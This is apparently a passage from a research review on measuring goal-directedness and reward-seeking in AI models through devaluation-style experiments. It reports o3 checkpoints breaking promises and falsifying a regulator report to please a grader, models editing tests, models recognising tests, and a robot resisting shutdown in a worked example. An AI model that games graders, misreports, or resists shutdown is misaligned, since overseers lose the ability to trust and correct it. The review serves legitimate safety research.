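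A real blocked-path test would require the model to remember what it had found. In a version where the model saw only nearby squares until it explored further, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps unnecessarily and headed for dead ends it had already found. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model from late 2025, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Both models' prompts included their earlier moves, but their written reasoning dealt mostly with the next step. Arghal and colleagues give no failure rates because they used these informal trials only to decide what to study.

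### A key that opens nothing

The part of the study closest to devaluation used a key. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key first. It fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Another set had the key but no door. Its instructions were to use as few steps as possible, but the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

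Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions don't always override this association. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained at length how to pick up keys and open doors, even when there was no door. Replacing the key with an object that the prompt didn't discuss would help separate these explanations.

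The result can also count as evidence that the model is sensitive to outcomes. Without the door, the key no longer helped the model reach the goal, and the model mostly stopped collecting it. If the grids with a door are the valued condition and the others the devalued one, the devaluation index is (100 − 17)/(100 + 17), or 0.71. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, agents trained to open chests kept collecting keys that they could no longer use.

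The comparison with a rat's food is loose, because the key was only a means to the goal, and the goal kept its value. The model also hadn't practised collecting keys in these grids, so any habit it has came from unknown training material. The 17% figure may overstate the key's attraction, because the model would sometimes have crossed the key's square even if it had been empty.

The two-path grids were meant to address this last problem. Two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas indifference between the paths would give about 50%. In matching grids without the key, it reached the goal slightly more often (75.5% compared with 71.4%), and its routes were often different. However, Arghal and colleagues don't report how often it took the key's path when the key was absent. If it already preferred that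 path for some other reason, such as the order in which it reads the grid, the key would explain less of the 67.3%.

### Looking for the goal inside the network

Arghal and colleagues tested what the model had encoded about each grid by training probes to predict the contents of each square from its activations. A small neural network identified about 70% of the squares correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The neural network found the goal in 83% to 99% of cases and the agent in 72% to 100%, depending on grid size, but it also put these labels on neighbouring squares. When limited to one square for each, its predictions were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. It was much less reliable at identifying walls.

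The researchers then treated the decoded grid as the model's picture of its surroundings and worked out the best moves on it. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% on average were right on the decoded one. They take this as evidence that many failures come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion depends on the model sharing the probe's errors. It doesn't share some of them, because most of the moves that were wrong on the decoded grid were right on the real one. A wrong move could also match a distorted grid by luck, since only four moves are possible and more than one is often best. Randomly distorting real grids by about as much as the decoded ones, then counting how many of the wrong moves would be right on them, would give a useful baseline.

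Probes decoded the grid from the model's activity with 75% accuracy before its written reasoning and 60% after it. A different probe, trained to predict the next ten moves together, got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after it. For sequences of five moves or more, this probe did better with activity from before reasoning, but it still got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore seems to represent a rough map of the grid and some information about a route at first, and then to shift towards representing its next move.

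As with the cheese in the mouse's maze, the goal is visible in the input, so decoding its position doesn't show that the network uses it. To test this, Arghal and colleagues copied in activity from a run in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else and the best move was different. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once always changed it when done at either the text of the grid or just before the answer. But replacing all the activity at the grid's text is much like showing the model a different grid, and replacing it just before the answer may carry over a move the model had already chosen in the other run. Neither result identifies a goal representation that the model uses to select its moves.

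## Changing what a model believes its actions achieve or earn, from 2022

If an agent acts because of what it expects its action to achieve, changing that expectation should change the action. Since 2022, AI safety researchers have based definitions of agency and intention on this idea. In 2026, one group used it to test whether language models act to gain the approval of the programs that grade them.

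### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

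0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. An experimenter can reverse these odds by putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, which is a kind of reward revaluation, or by making the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four, which is a transition revaluation. A mouse that knows about either change should now choose left. Hershberger's chicks, which kept running towards a bowl that moved away as they ran, would fail this test.

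The same approach can separate what the mouse wants from what is only useful to it. Suppose the experimenter makes cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

This definition covers more than goal-directed behaviour, because it doesn't restrict how the agent finds out about the change. Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn from repeated trials and look at its behaviour once it has settled. A rat that pressed a lever purely out of habit would count as an agent, since it would eventually stop pressing if the lever no longer produced a reward. Distinguishing that rat from one that knows what the lever brings still requires an extinction test.

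Whether something is an agent also depends on what counts as the system. A thermostat isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone replaced the heater it controls with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent but the trained policy generally isn't, because its weights are frozen. Wang and colleagues' recurrent network is an exception, since it adapted to changing rewards with frozen weights, and a language model that adapts to its prompt may be another.

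### Acting for the sake of an outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define an agent as intending an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action were certain to bring about the same outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays 100 and the garage is worth 20 to Bob. The fire leaves him 80 better off than doing nothing would. If the insurer were going to pay regardless, doing nothing would leave him 100 better off, so he would leave the garage alone. He therefore intends to get the payment. If Alice's car were going to burn regardless, doing nothing would still gain him nothing, so he would still light the fire. Destroying the car is therefore a side effect that he foresees but doesn't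 intend.

The general condition is:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with the outcome fixed]

Here π is the policy the agent follows, π′ is an alternative, and U is how much the agent values the result. "Fixed" means the outcome is whatever π would have made it. Sometimes no single outcome satisfies the condition because the agent has several reasons to act. Alice might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, when none of these reasons would be enough alone. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that together satisfy the condition. Alice intends all three benefits, but not the newsletter she also receives. Steps towards a goal also count as intended, so a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on.

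Contingency degradation also makes an outcome available without the action, but Hammond's free water may have reduced pressing partly by making the rats less thirsty. Ward and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by keeping the agent's values the same and changing only what the alternative brings about.

It also depends on what the agent believes. Some students in Molinero and colleagues' experiment kept pressing because they hadn't noticed that waiting now earned more coins. By this definition, they still intended to earn coins.

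Since observers can't usually inspect an agent's beliefs, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the observer fixes that outcome. By this version, the CoinRun agents that ignored a coin right in front of them had not intended to get it. The two versions provably agree for an agent that always makes the best choice, whatever the observer changes, and stops an action as soon as it gains nothing from it. Real agents may do neither. For example, a rat that keeps pressing even when its outcome is fixed, because it has nothing better to do, would seem by this test not to have wanted the water.

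### Fixing outcomes for GPT-4

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version on GPT-4 in a handful of conversations. A user who feared they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests it gave its first answer to get the user to seek help.

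In another conversation, GPT-4 had instructions to get the user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but dropped the hints if the user had already mentioned a banana. It kept hinting if the user had mentioned an apple instead. The apple controls for the possibility that GPT-4 would stop hinting when the user named any fruit.

GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and claimed to already know how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have known from the start, and the name may have shifted its priority from being helpful to avoiding harm.

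On either explanation, the extra sentence changed more than the outcome. An experimenter could check this by naming the explosive in a message from a user who doesn't know how to make it. Any test that makes its change through the prompt has this weakness, because the words that set the outcome can also affect what the model notices and which of its aims it puts first. Ward and colleagues also report single conversations without success rates, so these conversations illustrate the definition more than they show what GPT-4 usually does.

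### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Developers train language models by reinforcement learning with a grader, an automated process that scores the model's answers. A model that has learned to seek high scores from the grader is hard to distinguish from one that does what its users want, because the grader usually rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believe the grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

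One of their tests uses a choice of programming style. In the language Python, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. Neither is more correct. The researchers make two copies of a model and give them opposite beliefs:

| | What the grader prefers | What users prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Comprehensions | Loops |
| Copy 2 | Loops | Comprehensions |

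To instil these beliefs, they train each copy on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, half about the grader and half about users. The documents describe only what each party wants, and never how AI models behave, so the model can't simply imitate them. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences. The measure is:

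gap = rate of comprehensions in copy 1 − rate of comprehensions in copy 2

If copy 1 uses comprehensions in 90% of its answers and copy 2 in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in favour of the grader. A general tendency to use comprehensions would raise both rates and largely cancel out. When averaging over many tasks, the researchers use a logarithmic scale, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further.

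As in a devaluation experiment, the new information comes in a separate phase and the test gives no feedback. Each copy serves as the control for the other.

The researchers first tried documents that described only one party's preference. This failed, because models with different aims changed their behaviour by about the same amount, whichever party the documents described. A model that aims to please its users and learns that the grader rewards comprehensions may reasonably infer that users like them too, and start writing them for the users' sake. In one trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of a fictional European regulation that required comprehensions. It reasoned in writing that the leadership would want to comply, so it used them. When the documents also state that users want the opposite, a model cannot please both the grader and its users, and its choice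 shows which one it follows.

### Checking the method on known aims

Before measuring models whose aims were unknown, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the party the model was trained to please. For example, when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, the gap was 81 points for the version trained to please the grader.

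The researchers then averaged the results over three matters of style and added three other kinds of coding task. The versions trained to please the grader and the leadership again behaved as expected, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on all three new kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues note that the original model already leaned that way and that the training to please users had worked least well. Both explanations are plausible, but they also show how the test could give a wrong result for a model whose aims nobody knows. A gap near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't trying to please either party.

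### Keeping a promise when the grader rewards honesty

They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed only to improve its capabilities. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law, which served as a control. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing the documents in general, all the gaps would probably have widened. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

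A further experiment replaced programming style with honesty. The model had to finish a coding task that required an editing tool. To get access to the tool, it had to promise a supervisor never to use it. It could then keep its promise and fail the task, or break it and succeed. One copy learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 runs:

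| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one in a second test, where the model could succeed by falsifying a report to a regulator.

The late checkpoint's rate of breaking promises was already close to 87% before it learned anything from the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task left that rate about the same, while believing that the grader rewards honesty nearly eliminated broken promises. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that so many documents about honesty made the models think about it more, whichever behaviour the grader was said to reward. The difference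 between the copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

None of these checkpoints had been through safety training, so the figures don't show how often the released o3 would break a promise. They also come from a single training run.

The researchers looked for the same effect in models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks scored only by test results, and both learned to edit the tests. On the comprehension question, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit them.

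Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. A model might take graders into account during coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. Most of the tasks in the study were short, and in some of the more complicated ones the models often failed to recall what they had learned from the documents.

The experiments also don't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to get something else, such as avoiding changes to itself in further training. Kenton and colleagues' cheese example suggests a test. An experimenter could teach a model that its scores no longer have consequences, then see whether it still does what the grader prefers. This test would also be closer to devaluation than the experiments so far, which have changed what earns approval but not its value.

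### Subjects that recognise the test

Unlike a rat in an extinction test, a language model may well guess what the experimenter hopes to find. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also took the conflict for a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred. Judged by their code alone, all three would seem loyal to users or developers, although at least one was openly seeking the grader's approval. The researchers' hand-picked examples don't show how common the problem is.

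A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal that the model is aware of a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of this awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes. This happened even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

Putting the beliefs into the weights removes the most obvious clue, because the prompt contains only the task. It also makes it easier to give a model beliefs that it would probably reject if it read them in a prompt, such as the belief that OpenAI's leadership insists on loops.

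The task can still look like a test. In one published example, the late o3 checkpoint considered whether the broken-promise task was a test of honesty. It decided that the grader would check only whether the code passed, and broke its promise. This suspicion didn't invalidate the measurement, because the model still acted on its beliefs about the grader. The measurement could mislead if a model sought the grader's approval and also wanted to hide this from the experimenter.

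A more capable model might also detect that someone had planted the belief. Højmark and colleagues searched the models' responses for signs of this and found no clear cases, but they are unsure whether the method will keep working as models improve. Another limitation is that each trained copy is a different model from the one the researchers want to understand. The copy trained on the opposite belief controls for much of this difference, but the researchers didn't broadly compare the copies with the original on unrelated tasks.

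### Same behaviour, different beliefs

Even an agent that hides nothing can be impossible to predict from its past behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* with an AI system that chooses between two treatments. Its goal is for as many patients as possible to do well, and its beliefs about ordinary patients are exactly right. Hospitals then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a set level.

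Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that the system might hold. Both fit every observation of ordinary patients, but they imply different shares of patients who would do well:

| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| Taking the second drug, first set | 20% | 80% |
| Taking the second drug, second set | 80% | 40% |

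The system would choose treatment 1 for the new patients under the first set of beliefs and treatment 0 under the second. The choices can differ because only 40% of ordinary patients have blood pressure at the level the drug produces. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that level, so the two sets of beliefs can differ about their response.

Bellot and colleagues also calculate how much past behaviour rules out. For the new patients, the advantage the system sees in treatment 1 could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, where −1 to 1 would mean that nothing is known. The range widens if the system's real goal is only a stand-in for health. If its own measure rates healthy patients as healthy at least 90% of the time, the range becomes −0.64 to 0.82. If nothing is known about how the measure relates to health, the range is −1 to 1. The same happens if the system learns that something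 about the patients has changed but not how.

Observing the system in more environments narrows the range, which is a good reason to run experiments instead of only watching. Richens and Everitt had already proved a more encouraging result in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024): an agent that keeps choosing well across a wide enough variety of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, and an experimenter can recover that model from its choices. Their algorithm mixes two conditions in different proportions and looks for the proportion at which the agent switches actions.

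*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains the idea with another choice between two treatments. Suppose an agent knows that treatment A works for half of all patients, and that treatment B works only for people with a certain gene. If it switches from A to B once the share of patients with the gene reaches 62.5%, it must think that B works for 80% of people with the gene, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

This calculation assumes that the experimenter knows the agent's goal. The agent would switch at the same point if it thought B worked for everyone with the gene but valued each success only 80% as much, perhaps because of side effects, so the experimenter can't tell the two explanations apart from behaviour alone. Højmark and colleagues instead set the model's beliefs and use its choices to infer whose approval it wants.

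### Whether there is a goal to find

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no test can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with measures based on how well the pursuit of a goal predicts an agent's behaviour. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so random wandering looks the same as an optimal search. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, these measures also can't distinguish a mouse that wants to reach the hole from one that moves at random.

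These cases are less of a problem for experiments than for definitions, because in a revaluation or route-blocking test the experimenter makes sure the agent's choices affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that Everitt and colleagues' adjustment for ability could help with agents that can't reach the goal at all.

It is harder to decide how finely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to stop another mouse from eating it. Rajcic and Søgaard think that attributing goals depends on the observer's framework because so many descriptions are possible.

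Experiments can still rule out some of the descriptions. Adams and Dickinson never listed everything their rats wanted, but by making one of two foods disgusting they showed that the rats weren't pressing for just any food. Doing the same with cheese could test whether the mouse was after cheese or food in general. The experimenter chooses which descriptions to compare and the mouse's behaviour shows which fits better, but the result covers only that comparison. Højmark and colleagues similarly acknowledge that some party they didn't test might influence their models more than the grader does.

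Looking inside the agent may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. But these networks only sorted data points and never acted to bring anything about, so it isn't clear that they had goals. The classifier also used raw weights, whereas Mini and colleagues steered a maze-solving network by changing its activations. Arghal and colleagues accept that behaviour alone is not enough, so they combine it with probes.

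Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations and see how goal-directed behaviour develops, without first deciding what the goals are. They accept existing measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. They also acknowledge that people's uses of AI agents keep changing, so simulations built today may not reflect how agents are used later.

Research on whether language models have anything like pleasure or pain faces a similar difficulty. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) reviews three studies that found internal states or patterns of choice resembling such feelings, and argues that the evidence doesn't distinguish such feelings from preferences, value judgements or role-play. In one study, for instance, a model used the same internal representations for its own apparent emotions as for those of users and fictional characters. The late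 o3 checkpoint might also have been playing a part, that of a model that wants a high score. Its promise would still have depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, but the experiment can't show whether it would play the same part elsewhere.
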